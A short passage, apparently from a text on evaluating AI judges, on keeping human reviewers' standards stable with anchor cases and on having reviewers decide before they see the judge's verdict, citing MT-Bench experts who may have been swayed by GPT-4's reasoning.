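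Reviewers' standards can also drift, for example when they tire or new staff join. Overseers can check for this by mixing cases with settled answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, much as they use anchor sets for a judge. Reviewers should also decide before they see the judge's verdict. Otherwise the judge's reasoning may lead them to drop a correct objection, as GPT-4's may have done with some of the MT-Bench experts.
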